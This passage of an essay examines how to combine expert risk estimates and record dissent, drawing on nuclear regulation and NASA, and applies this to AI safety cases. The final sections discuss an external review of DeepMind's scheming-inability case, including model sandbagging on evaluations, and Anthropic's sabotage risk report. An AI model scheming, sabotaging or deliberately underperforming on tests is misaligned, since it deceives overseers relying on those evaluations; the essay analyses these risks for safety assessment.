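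Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA* (probabilistic seismic hazard analysis), explain the disagreement with a coin-tossing game. Tim has two biased coins, which land heads 40% and 30% of the time. Tom has three, which land heads 70%, 70% and 80% of the time. If someone picks a boy and then one of his coins at random before every toss, about 54% of tosses will be heads in the long run. But if the same boy tosses the same unknown coin every time, the long-run share of heads will be 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%, not 54%.

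Marzocchi and colleagues think seismic hazard resembles the second game, because one unknown rate applies at a site year after year. They therefore want analysts to report the full distribution. If a single number is required, they think the mean is no better justified than the median.

That last step seems too strong. Someone betting on a single toss should put the chance of heads at 54% in either game. A board deciding about one model for one year is making that kind of bet. McGuire, Cornell and Toro therefore seem right about the board's decision, provided the weights express what the board believes.

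The mean is misleading over longer periods. If the fifth expert is right this year, they will also be right next year, as long as nothing about the model or its users changes. Treating 1.04% as a fixed yearly rate ignores this and gives a 19% chance of at least one attack in 20 years. Calculating the 20-year chance from each expert's figure and then averaging gives about 14%. That average combines a 64% chance if the fifth expert is right with a chance of 2% or less if one of the others is.

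When there are few experts, nearby percentiles can also differ sharply. In the example, the 75th percentile is 0.1%, which passes, and the 85th is 5%, which fails by a factor of 25. Software can soften the jump by interpolating between estimates, as OpenQuake's *Logic-trees* describes for a widely used hazard program. That would put the 85th percentile at roughly 1.3%, but this figure is interpolated between two experts' estimates that differ by a factor of 50.

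Both sides also have to say what the weights mean. The weights can be probabilities only if the branches exclude one another and cover every possibility. Bommer and Scherbaum (2008), in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, doubted that real logic trees can meet this requirement. Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, argued that a related objection is an obstacle only for people who think a branch represents a model as "true". Others read the weight as the chance that a model is the one that should be used.

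The true chance of an attack might be a figure that none of the five experts gave, such as 0.7%. Marzocchi and colleagues propose treating the available estimates as a sample from a wider distribution and inferring that distribution. For example, fitting a bell curve to the five estimates on a logarithmic scale gives about a 37% chance that the true figure exceeds the limit, although only one of the five experts gave a figure above it. Five points are a weak basis for a curve, and the method requires an unbiased sample, which a company that picks its own panel can't easily promise.

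When experts give whole distributions, the analyst must also choose what to average. Suppose one expert sees a 1% chance of an attack killing more than 10 people, and another sees a 1% chance of one killing more than 1,000. Averaging the death tolls gives 505. Averaging the probabilities instead means finding the toll at which the two experts' chances of a deadlier attack average 1%. If the first expert thinks attacks that large are practically impossible, the second must see a 2% chance of exceeding that toll, which could be well above 505. For earthquakes, Bommer and Scherbaum suggested that averaging the ground motion at a fixed probability may suit engineering practice better than averaging the probability at a fixed ground motion.

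A limit of "0.2% a year" is incomplete unless the company says whether it applies to the mean or to a particular percentile.

### Cooke's method: weights based on test questions

Equal weights treat a careful expert and a careless one alike. Cooke's method, which Roger Cooke set out in a 1991 book, bases the weights on how well the experts answer test questions:

1. The experts answer perhaps ten questions from their field. The analyst knows the answers and the experts don't. For each quantity they give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile.
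2. The analyst counts where the true values fall. For a well-calibrated expert, about 5% should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and the 50th, 45% between the 50th and the 95th, and 5% above.
3. The analyst calculates how likely a well-calibrated expert would be to fit this pattern at least as badly by chance. This is the expert's score for statistical accuracy.
4. The analyst multiplies it by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert whose accuracy is below a cutoff gets no weight.
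5. The analyst combines the answers to the real questions in a linear pool with these weights.

The scoring penalizes overconfidence heavily. An expert who answers ten questions and has five true values in each of the two middle intervals scores about 0.55 for accuracy. An expert who has three true values below the range, three above it and two in each middle interval scores about 0.002. Before the analyst considers information, the first expert has about 300 times the weight of the second.

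Such weights could easily reverse the result in the five-expert example, so that whether the company releases the model would depend on how the experts did on the test questions. The mean would drop below 0.2% if the fifth expert's weight fell below about 3% and the other four shared the rest equally.

Testing performance weights on the same questions used to set them overstates how well they work. Colson and Cooke (2017) therefore split the questions from 33 studies, using 80% to set the weights and the rest to test them. On a measure that combines accuracy and information, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies.

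That is good evidence for performance weighting, though it comes partly from the method's inventor. The combined measure hides the fact that, on the held-out questions, the performance-weighted panels were less statistically accurate than the equally weighted ones and won because their ranges were much narrower. That trade may suit a forecaster of crop yields, but it looks worse for a safety case, because a narrower range is more likely to leave out the disaster.

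Clemen (2008) had tested performance weighting on 14 studies by leaving out one question at a time, and found no significant advantage over equal weights. Cooke objected that this test is unfair to performance weighting, since leaving out a question increases the weight of the experts who answered it badly. The later splits reduce that problem. But they can't show whether skill on the test questions carries over to the real question, because usually nobody learns its answer.

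### Test questions for rare AI harms

Some test questions for AI experts already exist, or would have if someone had asked in time. Before AISI's hacking exercise, an analyst could have asked experts how many of the 43 runs would go beyond the intended scope. Before METR's 2025 trial, they could have estimated how much AI tools would speed up experienced developers. Others are easy to write:

- What share of a new set of laboratory-planning tasks will the model complete?
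- How many hours will hired attackers need to break a new safeguard for the first time?
- How many novices out of 40 will finish a procedure with the model's help?

These questions test how well experts understand what models can do and how well safeguards hold, but not whether they know how many people want to carry out an attack or what usually stops them. To test that knowledge, an analyst might use historical cases that the experts haven't studied, but few such cases exist, and the attackers in them didn't have these models. A biosecurity specialist could also do badly on questions about AI and still understand attackers better than anyone else on the panel.

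Rarity is a harder problem. Serious attacks are so rare that a few years without one are weak evidence about which expert is right. An analyst would need more than 2,500 independent cases in which an event could have happened but didn't to favor, by ten to one, an expert who says 0.01% over one who says 0.1%. No company can collect that many comparable questions about serious attacks.

The NRC has seen experts struggle with very small numbers. In a study of leaking valves, the experts trained on questions with known answers, but the probabilities in those questions were far larger than the failure rates they then had to estimate. In another study, of human error, most of the experts were uncomfortable with their own estimates of very low probabilities, and one said, "I had no idea what they actually meant." The study's leader gave the experts specific training before the next session, after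 which their estimates became more consistent.

The training may make experts more consistent without making them more accurate, but it is cheap and AI companies could copy it. They could also use test questions to decide how much weight to give each expert's estimates about the steps leading up to an attack, such as whether a safeguard will hold. Using the same weights for the final probability would assume that skill at estimating common events carries over to rare ones, which nobody has demonstrated for AI.

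### What the US nuclear regulator advises

The NRC wrote its 2024 guidance for its own staff, who use expert judgment on many subjects besides earthquakes. Under the guidance, which doesn't endorse a formula, the people who will combine the estimates should choose an approach carefully and agree on it with the experts and the sponsor.

The guidance is firmer about record-keeping. The integrators (the people who combine the estimates) must preserve every expert's input, explain why they chose their technique, and document how they treated outliers. They must also document how much the differing views changed the combined result and how those views might affect its intended use. To find out, they apply the preliminary result to the decision it is meant for. In the five-expert example, they would then discover that one person's answer determines whether the model passes.

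If the experts' views are too far apart for one figure to represent them, the NRC wants the output to include each significantly different view. An analyst can then put each view directly into the risk calculation or use the views as extremes in a sensitivity analysis. The experts also review the combined result at a final workshop, which the NRC says past projects have undervalued. Some ran out of time or money before they finished combining the views.

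The NRC's examples show that a whole distribution can hide disagreement too. In one project, analysts fitted a standard curve, the beta distribution, to the experts' estimates so that existing software could use them. In a few cases, this may have hidden two or more peaks in the estimates, which represented competing "models of the world". To estimate how long some electrical faults last, analysts averaged the experts' inputs and treated the averages as exact. The project's reviewers thought the result probably understated the technical community's uncertainty.

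The NRC guidance says that experts on an unbiased panel that does its job should ideally get equal weights, but that unequal weights may be worth considering if the panel is unbalanced or some experts ignore part of the evidence. It mentions Cooke's approach as one option. But it acknowledges that its discussion of weights "arrives at no effective recommendation" and suggests that NRC staff decide whether weighting is acceptable at all. An AI company that uses unequal weights therefore can't cite the guidance as support and has to defend them itself.

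### Attaching probabilities to a whole safety case

Besides pooling several answers to the same question, a safety case has to combine answers to many different questions, and small doubts add up quickly. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues tried combining answers for a small part of an argument about cyberattacks, the claim that a company would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline within seven days.

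The claim depends on detecting the attack within a day, revising the safety case within five days, and switching the system off within one more day. Each of these three steps has a probability given its evidence and another for a supporting assumption, such as that a drill represents real conditions. The assumption connecting the steps to the main claim also has a probability, making seven in all. Barrett and colleagues give them illustrative values between 0.6 and 0.9.

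They combined the seven probabilities in two ways. The product method assumes the probabilities are independent and multiplies them, which gives 0.17. The sum-of-doubts method subtracts each probability from one, adds up these doubts, and subtracts the total from one to get a lower limit on confidence. Here the doubts add up to 1.5, so the lower limit is zero.

To reach 95% confidence in the claim by either method, each of the seven probabilities would have to be about 99.3%. With 50 elements, each would have to be about 99.9%. Experts can rarely justify that much confidence about how executives will behave in a crisis.

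These methods also penalize thoroughness, because every extra step that carries any doubt lowers the total, even if it makes the argument clearer. Separate lines of evidence for the same claim should raise confidence, but neither method accounts for that. Barrett and colleagues agree with Bloomfield and Rushby, whose assurance method they were applying, that the numbers are more useful for comparisons than as absolute values. Removing the doubt about undetected attacks raised the product from 0.17 to 0.25, while removing the doubt about executives ignoring the shutdown protocol raised it only to 0.20, so a team with limited time would investigate undetected attacks first.

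Even 95% confidence in a safety case's argument may not be enough to show that the risk is within the limit. Suppose the limit is a yearly risk of 0.2%, and the safety case argues that the risk is 0.05%. If the risk would be 5% were the argument wrong, then 95% confidence in the argument gives an overall risk of about 0.3%, which is over the limit.

Barrett and colleagues tested their proposed Delphi method with language models in place of human experts. The panel consisted of 50 copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, in 40 expert roles such as macroeconomist. It ran for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure was a mean weighted toward the copies whose answers had changed least between rounds.

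On 100 resolved forecasting questions, this panel was better calibrated than the crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting site. The researchers then asked the panel about eight defeaters for the cyber case. It gave seven of them a 62% to 73% chance of being valid, and gave the eighth, that models would scheme to get around the tests, a 19% chance. Ten repeat runs produced similar answers, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points.

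Repeatability is useful to an outside reviewer, but 50 copies of one model are not 50 independent experts, and they may consistently repeat the same mistake. Kauk's finding that language models disagree much less than people about existential risk is consistent with this concern. A newer model would probably forecast better without making the copies any more independent. Favoring copies that stick to their answers also rewards stubbornness as much as knowledge.

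The stopping rule would fail for rare events. The five experts' estimates differ by a factor of 500, but the panel would have declared a consensus after the first round because their standard deviation is only about 2 percentage points. A panel estimating small probabilities should measure agreement in ratios, such as whether the highest estimate is within three times the lowest. Barrett and colleagues expected companies to use human experts for now, perhaps with help from models.

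### What to print next to the combined figure

Besides the individual estimates and the formula, a reader who wants to check an aggregate needs the weights and the reasons for them. The authors should fix the formula before they see the answers, and if they change it later they should report both results. They should also recalculate the result with each expert left out. For the five experts, with equal weights, the recalculated results are:

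| Estimate left out | Mean | Logarithmic pool | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.04% | 0.088% | 0.05% |
| 0.01% | 1.29% | 0.151% | 0.075% |
| 0.02% | 1.29% | 0.127% | 0.075% |
| 0.05% | 1.28% | 0.101% | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 1.27% | 0.085% | 0.035% |
| 5% | 0.045% | 0.032% | 0.035% |

The mean passes only when the fifth expert is left out, so the board should spend most of its time on that expert's reasons. The other two columns stay under 0.2% in every row. If a company published only the median column, it could truthfully say that no single expert affects whether the model passes. Readers would not learn that one of the five experts put the risk at 25 times the limit.

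## Recording dissent: practice in nuclear regulation and at NASA

Suppose the company publishes only the median, 0.05%, and releases the model. The expert who put the risk at 5% thinks this is a serious mistake. Another round of estimates wouldn't help, because everyone already knows that expert's number. The expert wants to contest the decision and get a written answer from whoever made it.

Panelists in an elicitation all answer the organizers' question, whereas an objector using a dissent channel chooses the subject and can raise something nobody thought to ask about, such as a missing test or a misapplied rule. METR raised this kind of objection to the reasoning in Anthropic's February report.

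If an employee disagrees but doesn't file an objection, probably nobody finds out, whereas the organizers of a five-person panel notice when one member doesn't answer. The number of dissents on file is therefore a poor measure of how much disagreement there is.

### The NRC's two routes

An NRC employee can file a non-concurrence, which is a recorded refusal to endorse a document that is still in draft. Once the agency has adopted a position, an employee can file a differing professional opinion, which is a formal written objection, even if their earlier non-concurrence was unsuccessful.

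The NRC set out the rules for non-concurrences in one directive (NRC, 2020) and those for differing professional opinions in another (NRC, 2023). It revised both processes in March 2026, mainly to speed them up. The rules described below predate that revision.

| | Non-concurrence | Differing professional opinion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the person objects to | A draft on its way to signature | A position in a signed and dated document |
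| Who could file | Employees who wrote, contributed to or were reviewing the draft | Almost any employee or contractor |
| Who reviewed it | The managers and staff handling the draft | A panel, normally of three people |
| Who approved the answer | A senior manager above the document's signer | Usually the director of the office that issued the document |
| Appeal | None, but the employee could file a differing professional opinion later | To the agency's executive director or the commissioners (employees only) |
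| Target time | The draft's own schedule | 135 business days, plus 77 for an appeal |

An employee who objected to a draft was supposed to talk to their supervisor first. If that didn't resolve the objection, they normally had five business days to submit a form giving their reasons. The supervisor added comments, a coordinator organized a response, and the form stayed with the draft so that later reviewers could read it before endorsing the document.

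The form accompanied any document that went to the commissioners. For example, in a paper on changes to routine reactor inspections, NRC staff told the commissioners that they had considered a non-concurrence about how inspectors screen their findings. A document normally had to wait until the process was complete, and managers weren't allowed to blame the objector for the delay.

An objection could still disappear from the official copy. If an employee asked to come off the list of people endorsing a draft, the agency removed their name entirely, although the supervisor had to tell the signer why. If a non-concurring employee later changed their mind, the official copy showed only that they agreed. A reviewer would learn more from seeing the original objection and what resolved it, just as they would from seeing the first-round answers in an elicitation.

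The form for a differing professional opinion required much more. The filer had to identify the disputed position, explain the objection and its importance for safety, describe what could happen if the NRC didn't accept it, and propose alternatives. They could also nominate panel members. These filings couldn't be anonymous, but a manager could file on behalf of someone who wanted to stay unnamed.

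The panel normally included one of the filer's nominees. Its chair was a senior manager or adviser, usually from another office and never the filer's supervisor. Before investigating, the panel wrote a short summary of the issues and asked the filer to agree to it. This was probably the best step in the procedure, because it made it harder for the panel to answer a weaker objection than the one the filer had made. The panel was not supposed to consider the filer's motives or qualifications.

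The panel then reported to the director, who could reject its advice but had to explain the decision in enough detail for an independent reader to follow. The filer had 15 business days to appeal and could not raise new issues. The appeal decision was final, and the filer had to carry out any resulting work even if they still disagreed.

The agency kept each case file for 30 years. It usually made a file public only if the filer asked, and the person who decided the case had the final say on what to release. Members of the public could also request the file under the Freedom of Information Act.

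The directives forbid retaliation, including harassment and bad performance appraisals. Employees could work on a dissent during paid hours and take complaints of retaliation to the agency's inspector general or to a separate federal office that protects whistleblowers. Managers could still take unrelated action against someone who had filed a dissent, and it may be hard to prove that an action is related to the dissent.

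### Separate comments from the reactor safeguards committee

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards is a group of outside specialists that advises the commissioners on reactor hazards. It gives its advice in public letters. Its members can't file non-concurrences, but a member who disagrees with a letter can attach signed comments to it.

Readers get the committee's conclusion and the objection together, and nobody has to approve the objection's release first. SSHAC peer reviewers, by contrast, are expected to give a single consensus view. NRC staff reply to the committee's letters, but a lone dissenting member has no right to a panel or an appeal.

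### Michael Peck and the faults near Diablo Canyon

From 2007 to 2012, Michael Peck was the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a two-reactor plant on the central California coast. In 2008 the plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), told the agency about a newly discovered offshore fault, the Shoreline. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Seismic Shift* (2013) describes the concern that the fault might cause more shaking than the plant was designed to withstand.

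PG&E published a fuller study in 2011. According to Peck's summary in the NRC's *Differing Professional Opinion* file on the plant, the study found that three local faults could produce significantly stronger shaking than the plant's "safe shutdown earthquake". The safe shutdown earthquake is the strongest earthquake after which the plant must still be able to shut down safely.

The difficulty was that Diablo Canyon had three design earthquakes. The "design earthquake" had a peak acceleration of 0.2g and the "double design earthquake" 0.4g. The third, for the Hosgri fault, which geologists had identified after the plant was planned, had a peak of 0.75g. PG&E's estimates for the three local faults were between about 0.6g and 0.7g, well above the double design earthquake but below the Hosgri figure.

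The three standards also made different assumptions about damping, which affects how strongly the plant's components respond to shaking. *Calculational garbage*, an article in the local weekly New Times, explains that the double design earthquake was considered the hardest standard to pass, even though its peak acceleration was lower than Hosgri's.

Peck believed that the double design earthquake was the standard that applied. On that reading, PG&E had to show that the plant's equipment would work under the stronger shaking, using the stricter assumptions, or get its license changed. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Diablo Canyon*, Peck found that PG&E had not fully evaluated whether a Shoreline earthquake could damage vital components, and that its related evaluations used methods the NRC did not accept.

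PG&E applied for a license amendment. In Senate testimony, the Committee to Bridge the Gap (2014), a group critical of the plant, said the NRC refused to consider the application because it failed to meet the agency's requirements in many places, and then let the plant keep operating.

Peck filed a non-concurrence in 2012 and a differing professional opinion on July 19, 2013. In the latter, he argued that the plant should shut down until PG&E could show that it complied with its license. A memo released by the NRC shows that the program manager assigned the case to Eric Leeds, the director of the office that regulated reactors.

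The review panel ruled against Peck, the New Times reported. The agency held that the plant could withstand any shaking from the Shoreline fault, and that there was "more than one appropriate evaluation method" for the new information, as quoted in the Santa Barbara Independent. Peck appealed, arguing that the plant was operating outside its license, and lost again.

Peck had asked the NRC to publish the dissent. In its statement *Diablo Canyon*, Friends of the Earth, a group campaigning against the plant, complained that the agency still hadn't done so when the Associated Press revealed the dissent in August 2014. The agency released its response on September 10, almost 14 months after Peck had filed, according to New Times' *Solid Ground*. In a newspaper article that month, *How the NRC got it wrong on Diablo Canyon*, Peck (2014) wrote that the agency had carefully considered the recommendations,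 but evidently thought it had reached the wrong answer.

Later evidence partly supported each side. On the day the NRC released its response, PG&E published new surveys showing that the Shoreline fault was longer than the company had thought and could produce a slightly larger earthquake. PG&E still estimated that the shaking would stay within the Hosgri level.

After the Fukushima accident, the NRC made the operator of every US nuclear plant reassess the site's earthquake hazard. PG&E used the SSHAC procedure, and in 2015 it again estimated stronger shaking than the double design earthquake would produce. The NRC required a detailed risk analysis, reviewed it, and decided in 2019 that PG&E's plant needed no further changes.

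Peck was right that the possible shaking exceeded the double design earthquake, and the NRC's later analysis supported its view that the plant was safe enough to run. Neither finding settles whether PG&E was complying with its license, which was Peck's main point. The two sides were largely answering different questions. A short statement in 2012 explaining that the shaking exceeded one standard but not another, and why one was chosen over the other, would have given the public most of the information it needed.

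### How often staff dissent, and whether they are afraid to

The NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) gives the number of cases opened each year:

| Year | Non-concurrences | Differing professional opinions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | 12 | 3 |
| 2015 | 13 | 1 |
| 2016 | 22 | 4 |
| 2017 | 16 | 11 |
| 2018, to August | 4 | 4 |

This averages about 20 cases per full year, at an agency that makes thousands of decisions. By March 2026 the rate had fallen to about 10 a year or fewer, according to Mike King, the agency's executive director for operations. Staff might be settling more disagreements informally, or fewer might be willing to file. The agency has also become smaller. The counts alone can't show which explanation matters most.

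Neither these figures nor the NRC's (2014) review of differing professional opinions shows how many objections changed a decision. Staff had filed 28 such opinions since 2004. The agency had decided 24 of them, and one had been withdrawn. The closest thing to an outcome measure is a survey of past filers, which nine of the 12 who still worked at the agency answered. All nine felt that management had heard them, eight felt fairly treated, and seven thought the process had added value to the final decision. Six had received an award.

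That is a good result for a process in which many people presumably lose. But the survey left out everyone who had quit, including anyone who quit because of how colleagues treated them after they filed. An objection can also be useful without changing the outcome, for instance by improving an explanation.

The NRC was encouraged that only 15% of all staff said they would be unwilling to file a differing professional opinion. It seems more worrying that, in the same review, 18% thought filing could hurt their career and another 46% weren't sure, leaving only about a third who were confident it wouldn't. Someone willing to file over an imminent disaster could still decide that an ordinary doubt about a calculation isn't worth the risk.

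### What changed in 2026

The NRC is under pressure to license reactors faster. Congress told it to keep a dissent's effect on its schedule proportionate to the safety issue at stake, and a presidential order demanded broader reform. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) describes the resulting time targets. The agency now aims to process non-concurrences in 11 to 15 business days, where they had been taking 59. It cut its target for differing professional opinions from 135 business days to between 11 and 21.

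To meet the targets, the NRC now assigns staff to work only on the dissent until the review is finished, instead of fitting it around their normal jobs as before. It also checks whether it has already answered the same objection, and uses a new screening tool to rank cases by their importance for safety. King said the changes would not make reviews less thorough.

Full-time reviewers are clearly an improvement, and an answer that takes years is of little use. But there is little evidence that reviewers can work this fast. The agency had tried the new process on two non-concurrences, which took an average of 7.5 business days, and King mentioned no trial on a differing professional opinion. A panel reviewing a case like Peck's would have 21 days to work through decades of licensing documents.

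Ranking cases by importance is also difficult when people disagree about how important they are. Peck thought the plant should shut down, while the managers who disagreed saw no pressing danger. If people who share the managers' view do the ranking, the most serious objections could get the least attention.

On September 18, 2026, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray asked the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, to let them see the dissents over the wider overhaul. They are the leading Democrats on the congressional subcommittees that set the agency's budget. According to their letter, 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents are under revision (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

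Kaptur and Murray asked for every non-concurrence and differing professional opinion about these changes, with management's response to each. They also asked for the safeguards committee's letters, the staff's replies, and any additional views from individual commissioners. They gave the NRC 15 days to respond, until October 3. As of early December, the NRC did not appear to have published a reply. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether its experts broadly support the overhaul or have objected to large parts of it.

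The safeguards committee may soon have fewer chances to object as well. In November the NRC announced a rule that focuses the committee on new kinds of reactor and other important safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). In an investment newsletter, *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, Gayed (2026) counts 85 license renewals that would no longer need the committee's review. The public can comment on the rule until December 17.

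The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the rule. Democrats in Congress had warned in July about a bill with a similar aim (Patteson, 2026, *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors*). Routine renewals may not be the best use of the committee's limited time, but if the committee doesn't write a letter about a plant, a member worried about that plant has nothing to attach comments to.

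### NASA's formal dissent rule

NASA strengthened its rules on dissent after the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth in 2003. Foam had hit the wing during launch, and managers had turned down engineers' requests for pictures of the damage. NASA had already lost Challenger in 1986 after managers overrode engineers' advice not to launch.

Under NASA's rules for space flight programs, a team member can agree with a decision, disagree but fully support it, or file a formal dissent. The second option resembles Beatty and Moore's description of someone who lets a group's position stand without believing it. A formal dissent is for a decision that the person thinks is against NASA's interests and important enough for higher management to review.

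The two sides write up the dispute together, setting out the facts they agree on, each side's position with its reasons and likely consequences, and what each side recommends. The document goes to the next level of management, and the level above that is notified. If there is no time to write first, they can present the dispute in person and document it afterward.

The manager who decides must write down the decision and send it to the dissenter and to the managers who were told of the dispute. The written decision then becomes part of the project's permanent record. A dissenter who isn't satisfied can appeal one level at a time, up to the head of NASA.

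The joint document is attractive because people who have to agree on the facts often discover what they disagree about. For Diablo Canyon, it might have fitted on one page, because both sides accepted PG&E's estimates of the shaking and disagreed about which design earthquake to compare those estimates with. But the dissenter has to write it with someone who may be more senior, and then appeal to that person's bosses.

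NASA partly solves this with "technical authorities", specialists in engineering, safety and health whose funding and reporting lines are separate from the projects they check. A project manager who wants to accept a risk to human life needs their agreement and the consent of the people who would take the risk.

The system had a public test in June 2006, when NASA was deciding whether to launch the shuttle Discovery. Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety, and Chris Scolese, the chief engineer, both opposed the launch. They wanted engineers to first redesign some of the fuel tank's foam, which might break off and damage the shuttle. Michael Griffin, who ran NASA, decided to launch anyway, arguing that a delay would squeeze the remaining shuttle flights into too little time.

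O'Connor and Scolese recorded their objections but chose not to appeal, because the crew could take shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and came back safely. This is weak evidence about who was right, since the shuttle would probably have returned safely even if the chance of losing it had been 1 in 50. Within days of the meeting, anyone could find out who had objected, why, and why Griffin had overruled them.

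### Shared features and common failures

NASA and the NRC both require an objector to put the disagreement in writing and a named person to answer it. Both let the objector appeal to someone above that person, and they keep the objection with the records of the decision. The safeguards committee's separate comments are also written and kept with the decision records, but they aren't guaranteed an answer.

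These systems often fail because answers come too late. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a case at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, where one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The license allowed the reactor to run for 10 days with one generator. The NRC extended this to 21 days and then to 62, and agency staff filed differing professional opinions against the extensions. The target for answering these opinions was 135 business days, or more than six months, so even an answer on time could have come long after the 62 days were over. An objection to a temporary or irreversible decision needs an answer before the decision takes effect.

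Independence is another weak point. The director who decided on a differing professional opinion usually ran the office that had issued the disputed document, and controlled how much of the file the public saw. A panel from elsewhere in the agency helps, but the director could overrule it. An appeal helps more, at least if the person hearing it hasn't already approved the original decision.

Staff may also not know whether their managers want them to use a formal dissent channel. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* recommended that management define its expectations for the process and communicate them clearly to staff. The agency has since rewritten its directives, but rules against retaliation won't reassure employees who have seen a colleague's career stall after that colleague filed a dissent.

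The last common failure is that everyone follows the procedure and then forgets the objection. The NRC's rules let it reject a repeat filing unless there is significant new information. This is reasonable, but it leaves the dissenter to notice the information and file again. When PG&E published its new hazard estimate in 2015, Peck's case had been closed for about six months. Decision-makers could avoid this by stating in their original answer what evidence would make them reconsider and who is responsible for watching for it.

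## Writing disagreement into an AI safety case

The NRC keeps each differing professional opinion in its own case file, so someone who reads the disputed document may never learn that anyone objected. People writing a safety case can avoid this problem by attaching each objection to the claim it disputes, since the argument is already divided into claims. Readers can then see the objection beside the claim and work out which later conclusions depend on that claim.

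### Attaching an objection to a claim

A defeater can target a claim, the evidence for it, or the inference that connects them. Suppose a company claims that its model can't help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, because novices using the model failed a laboratory trial. One critic might reject the claim, having seen a novice succeed elsewhere. Another might accept that the novices failed but doubt the inference, since the trial lasted only two days. A third might dispute the evidence, thinking the organizers miscounted the failures.

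A safety case should record which part of the argument a critic disputes. A critic may reject the claim because they think the model is dangerous, or may think the model is safe and reject only the inference from the evidence. METR, for example, agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic's staff survey did little to show it.

The authors then have to answer the objection, which they can do by supplying new evidence or changing the claim. The objection should stay in the document next to the answer, and the objector should say whether the answer is good enough.

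They can also accept the objection as a residual doubt, conceding that it may be right but judging the remaining risk tolerable. They then need to estimate how much risk the doubt adds and name the person who accepted it.

If nobody knows yet whether the disputed claim is right, the safety case should leave the objection open and give its conclusion twice, once assuming the claim is right and once assuming it is wrong. The board can then see whether its decision depends on the claim.

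### The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The argument has two main steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is and where it is running.
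2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, as shown by its results on tests of both.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes what six reviewers found when they each spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months. DeepMind clarified the safety case's main claim before the reviewers started and had a chance to comment on a draft of their review.

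The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that aims to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and listed concerns. Later, two of them each took one branch of the argument, looked for defeaters at every step, and then criticized each other's work. The team also made its own list of ways the model could cause harm and wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that part of the safety case fails.

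Their most important defeater concerns the first step. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. In reply, the reviewers cited two accidents. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, costing an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both accidents happened without any stealth, because someone had access to an important system and the ordinary checks failed.

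An invented example shows why this defeater's placement matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has the necessary stealth and, independently, a 20% chance that it has the necessary awareness. The chance that it has both is 2%. If severe harm doesn't require stealth, the relevant figure is the 20% chance of awareness, which is ten times higher even though the test results are the same.

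The defeater's strength depends on what counts as severe harm, which DeepMind had not defined in the safety case. The reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. The CrowdStrike failure meets this definition, but Knight Capital's loss does not. Elsewhere DeepMind had described severe harm as harm to humanity on a significant scale, and neither accident clearly qualifies. DeepMind could therefore answer the defeater by defining the term more strictly, but it would then have to explain why the safety case needn't cover a $2 billion failure.

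In the second step, the reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be if DeepMind's claims were true than if they were false. They answered in words because they thought numbers would be too subjective. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked the two abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). The model might also have tools or accumulated information in real use that it lacked in the tests.

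DeepMind itself listed several defeaters and said that its argument would still hold in the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that DeepMind had accepted the defeaters as residual doubts. But DeepMind had not estimated how much risk they added or explained why that risk was acceptable.

The scope of the argument was also unclear. DeepMind said it applied to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind also had not said what behavior would make the argument invalid, even though AI developers are trying to improve some of the abilities this model supposedly lacked.

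The list of faults is long partly because the reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe and applied the standards for a release decision, without knowing whether DeepMind had used the document for one. A research paper doesn't need a hazard analysis covering all of Google. The reviewers also praised DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly, which let them object to particular steps.

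The review ended after one round, so it doesn't show which objections DeepMind could have answered. It took about four person-months, which would be hard to repeat for every release. Barrett and colleagues say that with closer contact, they could have sent the safety case back early and asked for the missing information first.

### Anthropic's pilot report and its two reviews

Anthropic has published reviewers' objections alongside its own risk argument. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of Claude Opus 4 contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not negligible. They released the report with an internal review by the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team and an outside review by METR. Both groups accepted the overall risk level but doubted some of the arguments and evidence.

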